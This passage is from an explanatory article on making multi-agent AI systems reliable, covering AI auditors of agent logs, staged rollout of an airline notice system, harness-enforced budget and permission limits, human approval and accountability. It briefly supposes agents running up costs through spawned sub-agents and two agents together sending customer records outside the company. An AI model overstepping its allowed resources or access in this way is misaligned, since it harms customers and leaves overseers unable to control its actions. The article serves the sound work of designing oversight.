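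An AI auditor can still save time by suggesting where to look. Ma and colleagues' auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, detected all 44 seeded failures among 100 runs. It had to cite the steps behind each finding, and 80 of its 81 findings had citations that led to real steps in the log. When the same model wrote free-form reports, only 42 of 87 findings did. A real citation can still fail to support the claim, so somebody has to read it. The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a seeded failure. Some of those problems were real, but a company would need time to check them all. With Grok 4.20 Reasoning as the auditor, the same procedure detected only 18 of the 44 seeded failures, so an auditor needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

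The component that caused a failure may not be the best place to fix it. If the generator keeps getting departure times wrong, the easiest fix is the software check that compares them with the booking system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a related warning that the last visible error often shows where somebody detected a problem, not where it began.

### Releasing the system in stages

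Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute set out how a company can assess such a system, with support from the Australian government. They start with six ways in which agents can fail together:

- one agent's unreliable work spreads to others;
- agents lose or misread information, or talk in circles;
- agents on similar models fail on the same inputs;
- agents reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus;
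- an agent wrongly assumes what another knows or intends to do;
- agents with different goals produce a poor result for the organisation.

Reid and colleagues recommend estimating how likely each failure is through simulations, records of real behaviour, comparisons with a baseline, tests of particular abilities, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. None of these is convincing enough by itself. A simulation may leave out what makes real customers difficult, and records from a cautious trial may contain too few serious cases. They therefore want several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion, from tests that gradually increase how much harm a failure could do.

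The airline could first test the system on simulated cancellations. In the second stage, the system would write notices for real cancellations without sending them, and staff would compare them with their own. Next, staff would approve each notice before it went out. The airline could then send a small share automatically and increase it if the results held up. It should set in advance the conditions for moving to the next stage, such as no false promises in 300 consecutive notices, and for returning to an earlier one. Otherwise, a manager who has already promised a launch date may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

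Reid and colleagues' method helps measure a risk, but they deliberately leave open whether the risk is acceptable. That depends on how much harm a failure would do and how the airline handles the work now. If tired staff currently send one wrong notice in 50, a system that sends one in 200 may be an improvement. The comparison also has to cover the kinds of mistake, since staff might make 50 unrelated errors in a year, while one outdated policy page could lead the system to make the same false promise to every passenger on a plane.

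### Limits and human approval

Even a well-tested system needs limits that the harness enforces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in live systems, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. Many of these can happen to a single agent, but total resource use is harder to predict with a team of agents.

Suppose each agent may spend $2 and start three others, which may do the same, down to four levels below the first. The number of agents could reach

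1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

and the bill $242, without any agent exceeding its own limit. The harness should therefore set a limit on the whole job and deduct every agent's spending from it. Rounds need a shared limit too. A planner that can revise its plan five times, with four steps in each plan and three drafts for each step, can request 60 drafts.

Permissions raise the same problem. An agent that can read customer records and another that can send email may each look safe, but together they can send the records outside the company. Whoever approves the system should list what the agents could do together, assuming that any message from one agent may influence what the next one does.

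The system should ask for human approval just before an action it can't undo, and show the person the action's full effect. For compensation, the person needs to see the customer's total so far as well as the latest payment. They should also get no more requests than they can review carefully. Approving 400 notices in a day at 30 seconds each takes over three hours, and the later notices will probably get less attention. The tester can measure this by putting a few known faults into the queue, as with the critic.

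### Who answers for the result

Human accountability is one of the four main parts of the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The others are limiting risks in advance, technical controls, and user responsibility.

Accountability is hard to assign when no single agent caused the failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* concludes that news of the consequences has to reach someone who can act on it. In the compensation example, separate teams might run the support, billing and retention agents, and each could show that its agent stayed within its limit. Unless someone is responsible for the overall cap, nobody has the job of noticing when the total exceeds it. Ma and colleagues list this risk as a check that every role leaves to another.

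A company can avoid this by making one person responsible for each rule that several agents share. That person needs access to the complete logs and the authority to change the handoffs and stop the system. Whoever approved the arrangement should answer for failures caused by the arrangement itself, since the owners of the individual agents may have had no say in how the company connected the agents.

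Testing the system and tracing a failure are harder when the agents come from different companies. Reid and colleagues limit their advice to systems that one organisation controls, where someone can inspect and change every agent. An airline that buys its planner from one supplier and its critic from another should get both to agree, before launch, to share their logs and to specify who pays if a passenger receives a false promise, because after a failure each supplier will probably have test results showing that its own agent worked.
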